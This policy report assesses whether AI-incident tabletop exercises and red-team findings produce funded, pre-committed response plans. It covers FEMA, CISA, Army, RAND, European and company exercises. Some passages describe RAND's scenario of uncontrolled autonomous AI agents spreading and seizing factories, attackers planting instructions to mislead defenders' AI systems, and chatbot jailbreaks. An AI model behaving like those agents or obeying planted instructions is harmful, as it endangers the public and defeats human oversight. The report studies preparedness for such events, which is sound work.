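# Whether AI-incident tabletop exercises produce funded, pre-committed response plans

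## What a funded, pre-committed response plan is, and how an exercise is meant to lead to one

An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or the system malfunctions, in a way that causes or threatens harm. Governments, research institutes and AI companies rehearse such events in tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator describes a fictional emergency as it unfolds and the participants say how they would respond. They also use red teams, people or automated systems that attack or misuse an AI system to find and report its weaknesses.

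Both activities end in findings. A finding protects people only after someone takes responsibility for it, pays for the remedy, obtains the staff, equipment and legal powers it needs, and checks that it works. These steps are called follow-through. They should end in a pre-committed response plan, in which the trigger, the decision-maker, the money and the resources are set before the event. Most of the methods come from disaster management, where officials rehearsed floods, storms and chemical spills long before anyone rehearsed the failure of an AI system.

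### Tabletops, larger exercises and red teams

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the standard American exercise method. FEMA separates discussion-based exercises, such as seminars, workshops, games and tabletops, from operations-based ones, in which people act in real time. At a tabletop, the facilitator presents a list of problems and the players talk them through without deploying anything. The exercise is expected to produce recommended changes to plans and a written report.

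A functional exercise is more demanding because staff have to run the response in real time. Controllers send them scripted messages on a schedule, and a simulation team plays the absent organisations. The movement of people and equipment is usually still simulated. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move, often from several agencies at once.

These differences limit what each exercise can show. In a tabletop, an operations manager says she would disconnect a faulty AI service. In a functional exercise, she has to reach the vendor, find the right form and get a signature while messages pile up. In a full-scale exercise, her staff disconnect a working copy and carry on without it. A tabletop is a cheap and quick way to discover that nobody knows who decides, because it is enough that no one can answer when asked, but it is weak evidence that a plan would work.

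Red-teaming tests an AI system, not the organisation that uses it. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide deck from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) describes AI red-teaming as a time-bound evaluation of the risks an AI system poses, and lists three cases: a deepfake detector, a language model and a piece of hardware. In-Q-Tel also runs a 60-minute tabletop about a fictional deepfake detector, in which a data scientist finds bias in the tool while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. A red team would look for the bias, but the tabletop players have to decide what to do about it, whom to tell and whether to keep using the tool. Engineers can often fix what a red team finds, whereas acting on a tabletop finding more often takes a manager, a lawyer or someone with a budget.

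### The official cycle, step by step

The 2020 edition of HSEEP appears to be current. It replaced a 2013 version, and FEMA released it on 5 February 2020 (*NIMS Alert 03-20*, 2020). FEMA's policy is to review the guidance every six years "or as needed", which made a review due in 2026. In June 2026, however, FEMA proposed only to extend the existing HSEEP forms, including the one for after-action reports and improvement plans (Federal Register, 2026). It expects 471 responses from 253 respondents, at roughly 31 hours of work each, and some of its grants require the forms. The respondents are state, local and tribal governments, so an AI company that holds a tabletop does not have to submit these forms to FEMA.

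In a hypothetical example of how the steps connect, a county's emergency dispatch centre pays a vendor for an AI service that ranks non-urgent calls. The county wants to know what would happen if an intruder tampered with the ranking.

The planners begin with objectives, which FEMA wants to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's example, a city issues a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a chemical spill. The county might test whether staff can decide to disconnect the ranking service within 15 minutes of the first sign of tampering. Practitioners say clients often skip this step. In the trade publication IT Brew, Hurley quotes security researcher Brian Donohue on companies that hold tabletops because they heard it was a good idea and finish with "no real measurable outcome".

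The planners write the scenario only after setting the objectives, because it has to make the players attempt them. The county's scenario opens with an email from the vendor about a possible intrusion, followed by reports of chest pains being ranked below noise complaints. Evaluators sit in the room with a guide that lists the tasks to watch for and the time allowed for each. They might note that the head of IT said at 14:20 that operations decides, the head of operations said that only the vendor can switch the service off, the lawyer wanted to read the contract, and no one had made a decision by 14:35. Right after the exercise, the players hold a "hotwash", a short discussion of what went well and badly, and the evaluators compare notes in a separate debrief.

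Next, the evaluators compare what happened with the existing plans and look for the root cause of any differences. In the invented county, the contract allows the county to suspend the service, but the county has not delegated that right to anyone on shift. Another reason for the silence is that people would have to rank calls by hand without the service, and the centre has no money for the extra staff. A new phone list would not fix either problem.

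The after-action report gives an overview of the exercise, performance against each objective, strengths, and areas for improvement. The organisations that took part receive a draft and meet to agree on corrective actions, which are specific tasks to fix the weaknesses, with an owner and a deadline for each. The improvement plan, often an appendix to the report, lists these tasks. FEMA then wants the organisation to track every task to completion, validate the ones it has carried out, and decide which need testing in another exercise, but it sets no date for that exercise.

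FEMA's exercise method is weakest on funding. FEMA tells evaluators to ask whether a remedy needs other resources and how the organisation would obtain them, and it puts funding on the agenda of the workshop where officials plan several years of preparedness work. But while participants in the after-action meeting must agree on an owner and a deadline for each improvement task, the method doesn't require funds to be approved before the process is finished. FEMA also advises completing these tasks at the lowest level possible, which makes sense for a small fix such as adding a missing phone number but is awkward when a task needs a budget or a change in the law.

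FEMA's sample corrective action has the same weakness. A fictional city promises a seminar on roles, responsibilities and authorities to address confusion among the agencies that handle chemical spills, with planning complete in 90 days. The task is specific and has a deadline, but the city could finish it on time without giving any agency new powers, money or equipment.

### What Clarke and Dercon add

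In *Dull Disasters?*, Clarke and Dercon (2016) start instead with the money. They argue that three things must be in place before a disaster: an agreed, coordinated plan, a fast and evidence-based way to make decisions, and finance on standby to carry out the plan. Daniel Clarke, an actuary and economist, was then at the World Bank, and Stefan Dercon was chief economist of Britain's aid department.

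They argue that without finance in place, governments and donors start negotiating over who pays for what after an earthquake or a flood, and any existing plan becomes one more input to the bargaining. Because everyone can foresee this, nobody puts much effort into planning, and it becomes a box-ticking exercise. A sensible plan without political support or a budget, they write, is "just a piece of paper". Interviewed for Trumanitarian's podcast episode *Dull Disasters*, Clarke called a plan with no budget "more of an aspiration".

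In most emergencies, nothing happens until a leader decides to act. Clarke and Dercon propose reversing that default with a rules-based plan. When a measurement such as rainfall or an earthquake's magnitude reaches an agreed level, money is released to people who already have the authority to spend it. A leader who objects must step in to stop the response and justify doing so. The rules would cover a small set of precise first actions, leaving discretion for later stages and for cases where a rule gives the wrong result.

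Some evidence suggests that this works for weather. The Oxford Department of Economics' *Dull Disasters* page describes severe floods in Bangladesh in 2020, when a forecast and a pre-agreed plan let the UN's emergency fund make its fastest cash allocation up to then. Households received money before the water peaked, and the help was faster and cheaper than in earlier major floods. The account comes from Dercon's own university, so it is hardly neutral, but events happened in the order the book predicts.

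The main objection is political, and Clarke and Dercon concede most of it. Voters reward leaders who hand out relief and give little credit for losses that never happened, so a politician who commits to a rule in advance gives up something valuable. Their only answer is that good leaders should accept the loss. Applying the idea to AI raises another difficulty. Flood planners have decades of river data and don't face an attacker who might study the trigger and stay just below it. Clarke and Dercon limit their argument to natural hazards and warn against applying it simplistically to wars. The three parts are still a reasonable standard for AI incidents, but the trigger will be harder to write.

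### Six tests

FEMA's cycle includes owners, deadlines and retests. Clarke and Dercon add triggers and standby money, and they insist that the people who carry out a plan have the authority to do so. These are six tests of whether a response plan is funded and pre-committed.

The plan needs to name a specific post-holder as its owner, along with a deputy. Naming a department is not enough, because no single person would then have to explain a delay.

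The plan needs a trigger that staff can observe without first working out what went wrong. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so a trigger that waits for a diagnosis will come too late. The trigger also should not depend on proof of an attacker. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% involved no attacker, though the sample predates today's AI agents and the share may well have changed. Clarke and Dercon warn that in insurance, simple measurements are fast and cheap but sometimes wrong, while careful assessments are accurate but slow. Whoever stands to lose from the response, usually the vendor in the case of an AI service, should not control the measurement that sets off the trigger.

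Legal authority is a separate test from ownership. A plan can name the person who disconnects a service without giving that person the authority to do it. That authority has to come from a statute, a signed delegation or a contract clause.

A plan is funded if someone has already approved a sum that the decision-maker may spend once the trigger is met. An intention to seek funding is not enough. Resources need a separate test because money cannot produce trained staff at short notice. Clarke and Dercon's equivalent is the retainer, an agreement a government signs with construction firms before an earthquake so that they are ready to rebuild.

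Finally, the plan needs a retest that it could fail, preferably a functional exercise, because discussing a disconnection shows very little about whether it would happen.

Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Participants can name an owner during the exercise, but money and legal authority usually require approval from a finance office, a legislature or a vendor, so it makes sense to check those two first for stalled findings.

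### One finding, written well and badly

The invented county found that no one could say who is allowed to disconnect the compromised AI service. The table shows a complete improvement-plan entry for this finding, with everything except the retest due by 30 June 2027. It also shows, alongside that entry, what the county would have if it wrote only "improve coordination between IT, operations and the vendor".

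| Test | Complete entry | "Improve coordination" |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The deputy director of operations, with the night manager as deputy | Three groups and no person |
| Trigger | The vendor reports an intrusion, or an hourly check of 50 calls finds five or more badly ranked. The duty manager disconnects within 15 minutes unless the director countermands in writing | None |
| Legal authority | A delegation signed by the county executive, and a contract clause stating that suspension is not a breach | Unchanged; the lawyer is still reading the contract |
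| Money | $201,600 in an approved reserve, which the duty manager may spend once the trigger is met | None |
| Resources | A retainer with a staffing firm for ten trained call-takers within four hours; the old ranking software kept installed | None |
| Retest | An unannounced functional exercise on a night shift in October 2027. The county passes if the service is off in 15 minutes and the staff arrive in four hours | Nothing that an exercise could fail |

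The sum covers ten extra call-takers, round the clock, for 14 days at $60 an hour. The 14 days allow for a slow diagnosis. A false alarm would cost $14,400 for each day of ranking by hand, which the county can use to debate whether five bad rankings in 50 is the right threshold. A task such as "Improve coordination" gives the county no such basis for debate, and someone could mark it complete after any meeting between the three groups.

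When the county first writes the complete entry, it is still a list of promises. The plan passes the tests only when the delegation is signed, the reserve holds the money, the retainer is in force and the night shift has done the drill. Audits and closure rates can show whether organisations get that far, and a well-drafted entry at least gives an auditor something to check.

A half-good entry may be more dangerous than the vague one because it looks like progress. If the county had copied FEMA's sample, it would have promised a seminar on who does what in an AI incident, with an owner and a date. The owner could close the entry in good faith after the seminar, even though the duty manager would have learned there that nobody had given her the power to disconnect anything.

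### Why a playbook is not enough

A playbook is a written sequence of response steps, like the one CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, has published for AI incidents. Organisations can produce one without asking for money, which helps explain its appeal as the product of an exercise.

Brennen lists nine topics for an organisation's AI incident policy, including who takes part in the response, who decides, who is accountable, how to triage and verify an incident, how to preserve evidence and who revises the procedures later. She also wants every AI system to have, before deployment, a short-term containment plan that tells staff what to do with the system while engineers look for the cause of an incident. If an organisation followed this advice, its response would have an owner, and its triage rules might contain a usable trigger.

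A playbook covering Brennen's nine topics would probably pass none of the other tests. None of the topics is a budget, a supplier or a stockpile. Writing down who decides settles an argument inside the organisation, but it does not bind a vendor whose contract forbids suspension. Revising the procedures does not test them either. Brennen's list is a guide to writing policy, so these gaps are not faults in it. They become a problem when an organisation publishes the playbook and closes the finding. In the invented county, such a playbook would tell the duty manager to disconnect the service and rank the calls by hand, but she would still need the signed delegation and ten more people.

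## AI-incident exercises and what each left behind

CISA's playbook for AI incidents grew out of two tabletop exercises that the agency held in 2024. Few AI exercises can be traced so easily to a published document, and the playbook's later history is a fair indication of what happens to a document that nobody has to fund.

### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies and other governments, hosted the four-hour exercise, which brought together more than 50 AI experts. CyberScoop (2024) listed Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies, and the FBI, the National Security Agency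 and the Department of Defense among the agencies. Cybersecurity officials from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

CISA simulated a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system but did not disclose at the time what the incident was. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said only that the players dealt with current threats and with how government and industry could share information about them. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives as exploring opportunities for sharing information, examining how companies respond, identifying areas for improvement in response plans, and assessing what government and industry need to work together. These objectives are sensible, but they set no standard that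 a player could fail to meet, unlike FEMA's example of issuing a public alert within 15 minutes, which an evaluator can time.

In September 2024 CISA held the second exercise and tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This was good practice because it let the people who would have to use the playbook look for faults before publication. CISA had expected to publish by the end of 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The playbook came out in January 2025, seven months after the first tabletop, which is quick for a government agency.

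In the playbook, CISA describes how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them, what details to include, and what CISA may do with the information. All of it is voluntary, and a company decides whether and when to report, so the playbook contains no trigger that obliges anyone to start a response. It also gives nobody the power to issue orders and provides no money. In the invented county with the compromised dispatch service, the vendor might use the playbook to tell CISA about the tampering, and CISA might then warn other counties that buy the same service. That warning would be useful, but it would not resolve the county's own finding.

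CISA's objectives for the exercises went beyond sharing information to finding weaknesses in AI incident response plans and in organisations' ability to withstand a significant incident. The agency has not published an improvement plan that lists the weaknesses it found or the people responsible for fixing them. It would still be unfair to fault the information-sharing protocol for not being a response plan, and companies might well have stayed away from Reston if CISA had proposed compulsory reporting.

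The playbook also covers fewer kinds of incident than its title suggests. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) sorts AI incidents by the role AI plays. Nelson works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's general guidance on responding to cyber incidents. An attack on an AI system fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. The definition excludes incidents in which an attacker uses AI to deceive people, such as by writing better phishing messages. Nelson's other category is AI as a "force-multiplier", which includes an AI system that carries out an attack campaign autonomously. He does not say whether the definition covers this category, but a definition built around AI as the target fits it poorly. Many of the exercises described below are about AI on the attacking side.

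Nelson's May 2026 slides are the only visible sign that anyone has since built on the playbook. There is no public evidence of a revised edition, or of a company following the playbook in a real incident.

Meanwhile, the JCDC lost most of its workforce. It has only a small federal staff and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain relations with more than 100 agencies. Their contract expired on 25 July 2025. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the unit went from more than 100 contractors from the firm ICF to 10, and another confirmed a loss of more than 100. The money had not run out, but the request for a one-year extension was waiting for approval with, reportedly, more than a thousand others. The Secretary of Homeland Security had required her office to approve virtually every contract in the department. CISA kept the last ten contractors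 on emergency funding that it had to renew every two weeks. The agency said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but declined to identify them.

The rest of CISA shrank too. By May 2026 it had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An anonymous industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The playbook's only purpose is sharing that intelligence with CISA. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, and the agency says it plans to hire more than 300 people, although the president's budget proposal for the next year would remove as many as 766 posts. Still, the playbook became less useful even though its text did not change.

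### The Army's exercises, which led to a programme

The US Army has the clearest case of an AI tabletop credited with starting a programme. On 16 September 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives for an AI exercise. The Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* traces Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) to that meeting. Deputy Under Secretary David Fitzgerald leads the project (Song, 2026, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*). Its teams work on AI for the Army's internal business processes, on delivering AI models to units in the field, and on the supply chain for the Army's factories and depots.

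The chief executives came to discuss how the Army could adopt AI, and the project buys and builds AI tools, so neither is incident response. The case is evidence that an exercise can lead to a programme within months, but not that it can do so for an emergency that may never happen.

The second exercise came closer to an AI incident. On 27 April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike spent half a day at the Pentagon. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, took away 19 items "for reflection and improvement". According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*,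 the Army intended to begin pilots of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, using its existing powers to build prototypes quickly. The 90 days ended on 26 July 2026. The Army has not published the 19 items, so outsiders cannot check how many became pilots or how many needed something else.

The exercises probably led to quick results because the host controlled money and purchasing powers, so it did not need to persuade another department, and because the guests had something to sell. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said the purpose was to identify existing AI capabilities, not to develop new requirements from scratch. An exercise set up this way will tend to find that the Army needs more AI tools. The players did look at gaps in policy, but they were interested in those that might slow the adoption of AI. With so many suppliers in the room, they could easily overlook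 a missing delegation of authority, the sort of problem that held up the invented county.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, has run far more AI exercises than CISA or the Army. Its series is named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that, on one common definition, could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, wrote that the team had run 52 sessions by late 2025, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

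The exercise is deliberately designed to require no preparation from players. They usually act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on an emergency, and they debate what to recommend. The facilitator then moves the clock forward, generally worsens the emergency, and asks again for their recommendations. The first published report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a race rather than an accident. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year while an American company claims to have already reached it.

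The Robot Insurgency scenario is closer to this report's subject. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents that no one controls, and that the agents have spread through the world's digital systems and begun to take over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025.

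Fifty players took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth had government experience. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a point came up in, but not which ones, so a reader can't tell whether a point raised in two runs came from former deputy secretaries or from junior analysts.

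In all four runs, the players argued over who was responsible, because their response depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought Washington and Beijing would have to work together to lock down networks quickly. A government can't easily move forces against China while cooperating with it on network security. Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

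Players wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said that the United States had neither done the thinking needed to write one nor built the capabilities to carry it out. They also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for communications that a rogue agent could not have infiltrated. A team of officials could draft a shutdown plan in a few months, but backup systems for a country's food supply would take years and a great deal of money.

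Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that the players wanted, including a back channel to China and rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent. RAND calls their document an after-action report, but it lacks the improvement plan that FEMA expects to accompany one. It gives no owner, price or date for any capability. Smith and colleagues describe the list as a set of areas for investment by "the U.S. government or other actors". They plan to run more games, and in some they might give players a capability that earlier players lacked or a ready-made playbook to criticise.

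One reason for the missing owners is that no agency asked for the work. RAND initiated the exercises and paid for them from its own income and gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. This independence meant that no department could tone down an embarrassing finding, but also that no department has to respond to RAND. RAND invited current officials from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce and War and from the intelligence community, but those who took part in the two-hour games went back to offices with no deadline for acting on a report.

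The method also shapes the findings. RAND tells its notetakers to look for issues, capabilities and playbooks, including ones that players only imply, and every report in the series contains all three. Players who face a simulated catastrophe without tools will naturally ask for them. Their requests are good evidence of what experienced people feel they lack under pressure, but much weaker evidence that any particular item would help, and Smith and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

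Two later RAND reports follow the same pattern with other emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is encouraging in one respect, because health agencies already run surveillance programmes, so an official who agreed would know roughly which budget to increase. But it has little to do with AI. Early warning would help against any new virus, which makes it easier to justify than a capability useful only against a rogue agent.

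RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven two-hour games run between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

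Its recommendations come closest to the language of a response plan. RAND wants the government to clarify authorities, designate clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions, and set escalation strategies. These are sound recommendations, but designating leads is hard because each candidate agency has to accept the work or let a rival take it.

*Intelligence Rising*, an older game, is even further from emergency planning. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers turned it into a structured tabletop a year later. Players act as governments, including China's, and as AI developers such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game's three lead facilitators later wrote up what they had learned from games between September 2020 and July 2024, with an independent party questioning them to draw out the lessons. The facilitators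 were mainly interested in how AI might affect the world over ten years, and the game has no single incident for which a government could write a plan.

### Exercises with serving officials in Europe and Canada

When RAND took its method to Europe, the participants were instead senior policymakers in the governments whose crisis they were discussing, a difference that ought to matter for follow-through. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. RAND's European arm developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

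The officials played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the company that made FlowGPT, so acting against it would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to assess the model and depended on the company's own account of its risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so pressuring a single company no longer helped.

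Officials had no agreed threshold, so they lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary wave of cybercrime. Afterwards they included pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities. This directly supports setting a trigger in advance, and it comes from people who would have to use one. The FlowGPT story also complicates the choice of measurement, because a government that has funded the vendor has its own reasons to hope the reading stays low.

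The officials also saw public funding and procurement as leverage, because a government that funds or buys an AI model can require the developer to share information as a condition. Such a clause would cost little and need no new institution. The officials noted that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so ministers could not decide what to protect first. The three governments may have since begun work on some of this. The RAND report appeared five months ago, on 1 July 2026, and a new contract clause or threshold could easily take longer than that to become public, if a ministry publishes it at all.

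Canada's government went a step further by hosting a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, is explicitly preliminary and offers a basis for more detailed scenario planning, but it also calls on governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. These positions are slightly in tension, since a minister who agreed that the matter was urgent would first be advised to do more planning. Still, the Privy Council Office is far better placed than a think tank to assign that work to someone, because it is so close to the prime minister.

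### Legislators and AI companies

Members of Congress can approve spending, which most of the players described so far can only recommend. Members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China took part in a simulation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*, the exercise opened with Chinese military manoeuvres around Taiwan in 2027. Suspected Chinese cyberattacks then hit American ports, railways and airports to slow troop movements. The attackers used AI to steal credentials and interfere with logistics, and they planted instructions to mislead the defenders' AI systems. Players had to choose which networks to defend first and work out how to coordinate with the private companies that run them.

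An exercise like this can influence votes even if it produces no report, because a legislator who has spent a morning failing to protect a simulated port may be more willing to vote for port security. This effect is hard to trace because a vote has many causes and members rarely credit a simulation in public. A committee could make the link visible by citing the exercise in the report that accompanies a spending bill.

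AI companies know the most about their own systems and control them most directly, but outsiders know the least about these companies' exercises. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to an October 2026 Axios story reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that shuts down financial services, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in what a spokesperson called "preparedness exercises", and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

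The executives are reportedly preparing mainly for a political crisis. They expect a public revolt against the industry and want to influence the laws that Congress would pass afterwards, so their planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. A company can have good reasons for this, since a rushed law might well be a bad one. But an exercise about the hearings that follow a blackout does not establish who at the company would switch off the model during it. If the companies also rehearse the technical response, as OpenAI's statement may imply, they have not described the results. It is also unclear who at OpenAI would be responsible for those results, because the company disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by CTech. That team had assessed the risks posed by the company's models and developed ways to reduce them.

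### How the exercises score

The table compares each exercise with the six tests of a funded, pre-committed plan. "Absent" means the organisers have published their results and the item is not in them. "Not public" means a government or company may have the item but has not disclosed it. "Requested" means only that players or authors said the item was needed.

| Exercise | Named owner | Trigger | Legal authority | Money | Resources | Retest |
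|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two tabletops and playbook (2024–25) | A unit, not a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Most contractors lost in 2025 | Draft tested once, at a tabletop |
| Army, cyber defence (April 2026) | Not public | Not public | Powers to build prototypes only | Not public | Pilots intended | Not public |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency (2025) | Absent | Absent | Requested | Absent | Requested | Scenario repeated, no remedy tested |
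| RAND, Viral Uplift (2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requested | Scenario repeated, no remedy tested |
| RAND, Societal Warfare (2025–26) | Requested | Requested | Requested | Absent | Requested | Scenario repeated, no remedy tested |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France (2026) | Not public | Requested | Not public | Not public | Requested | Not public |
| Canada, Privy Council Office and CIGI (2025) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
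| House committees, Taiwan simulation | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's own exercises | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

No exercise in the table has publicly passed any test in full. Results are weakest in the money column, where no entry reads even "requested". Players asked for many things that cost money, but none of the published results attaches an approved sum to any of them. A finance ministry can't act on a request for "resilience", but even a rough cost estimate would give it a specific proposal to accept or reject.

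There can be good reasons for details to be "not public". Attackers could exploit a published threshold, and the Army has similar reasons to keep weaknesses in its networks secret. But an organisation can disclose that a plan has an owner, a reserve and a date for its next test without revealing the threshold. The Army, for example, named the head of Project ARIA without suffering any harm.

### What a research game can be excused

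RAND's researchers could fairly object to being scored at all, since a table with columns for money and legal authority judges their exploratory games as if they were rehearsals of a response plan. Smith and colleagues use games to explore a problem whose parts nobody yet understands, and they measure success by the questions the games raise. They doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, since no one knows what form AGI will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, and want the country to have thought about its options before those crises come.

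The objection is also practical. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to attribute an attack quickly. Suppose Congress had paid for an attribution centre the following month. In a later game, RAND might give players the correct attribution at once and find that they still could not shut anything down, in which case the centre would have been the wrong thing to buy first. Running that game takes a few hours of people's time, so it is reasonable to want it before spending the money.

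This fully excuses *Intelligence Rising*. It also excuses RAND's American games for leaving out funding amounts and signed commitments, which a think tank has no power to provide. It excuses the Canadian exercise's first report too, but the Privy Council Office cannot rely on it indefinitely. In Europe it excuses the researchers but not the ministries, because setting a threshold for declaring a crisis became senior officials' job once they discovered they lacked one.

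The objection applies less to CISA, which designed its exercises to improve response plans and to produce a document for use in real incidents. It also doesn't excuse the Army, which promised pilots by a set date, or the AI companies, which own the systems and the budgets and could write a complete plan without asking permission.

The excuse weakens with time, even for RAND. Girven says the series aims for "not prediction but preparedness", and preparedness requires someone to act on the answers. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026, which have now passed. By the tenth run of Viral Uplift, the need for early warning was no longer a surprise. RAND can't appropriate money, but for each capability its researchers could list the agency most likely to be responsible for it, a rough cost and the first decision that agency would have to make. They would probably get some of these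 wrong, but an agency that disagreed would then have to explain why the task belonged to someone else. A list addressed to "other actors" would probably get less of a response.

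## What happens to red-team findings about AI models

Unlike RAND, a company that red-teams its own AI model owns the model, employs the engineers who can change it, and can delay its release until they have finished. A red-team finding should therefore lead to a fix faster than a recommendation to a government would. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does, because AI companies tend to disclose more about the weaknesses they look for than about how long each one took to fix.

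### From report to release decision

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, a way to make a chatbot help with something its developer trained it to refuse, in this case a biological weapon. The tester sends the company a report with enough detail to reproduce the result. Someone there rates its severity based on how much harm the help could do and how many people could get it. Engineers then retrain the model or adjust its classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Testers retry the attack and variations on it, because a fix can block one version and miss another. Finally, someone with the power to stop a release decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

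Anthropic (2026) still lists a plan of this kind, from October 2024, on its policy page. Once a jailbreak came to light, staff would start on a patch, adjust the model's instructions as a stopgap if the patch took time, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. They would also retrain the classifiers and test them against the new attack. The sequence is sensible, but Anthropic called it non-binding and set no time limit for any step.

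In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, nearly three months early, thanks to an automated system. The goal covered only finding jailbreaks, and finding them faster helps if engineers can fix them at the same pace.

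Some red-team findings cannot be patched. If tests suggest that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the problem is the model's ability, and the company has to decide what safeguards the model needs before anyone outside the company may use it. Several companies have tried to decide this in advance.

### Tying an ability to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first to follow, within a few months. Anthropic has explained the changes to its policy in unusual detail.

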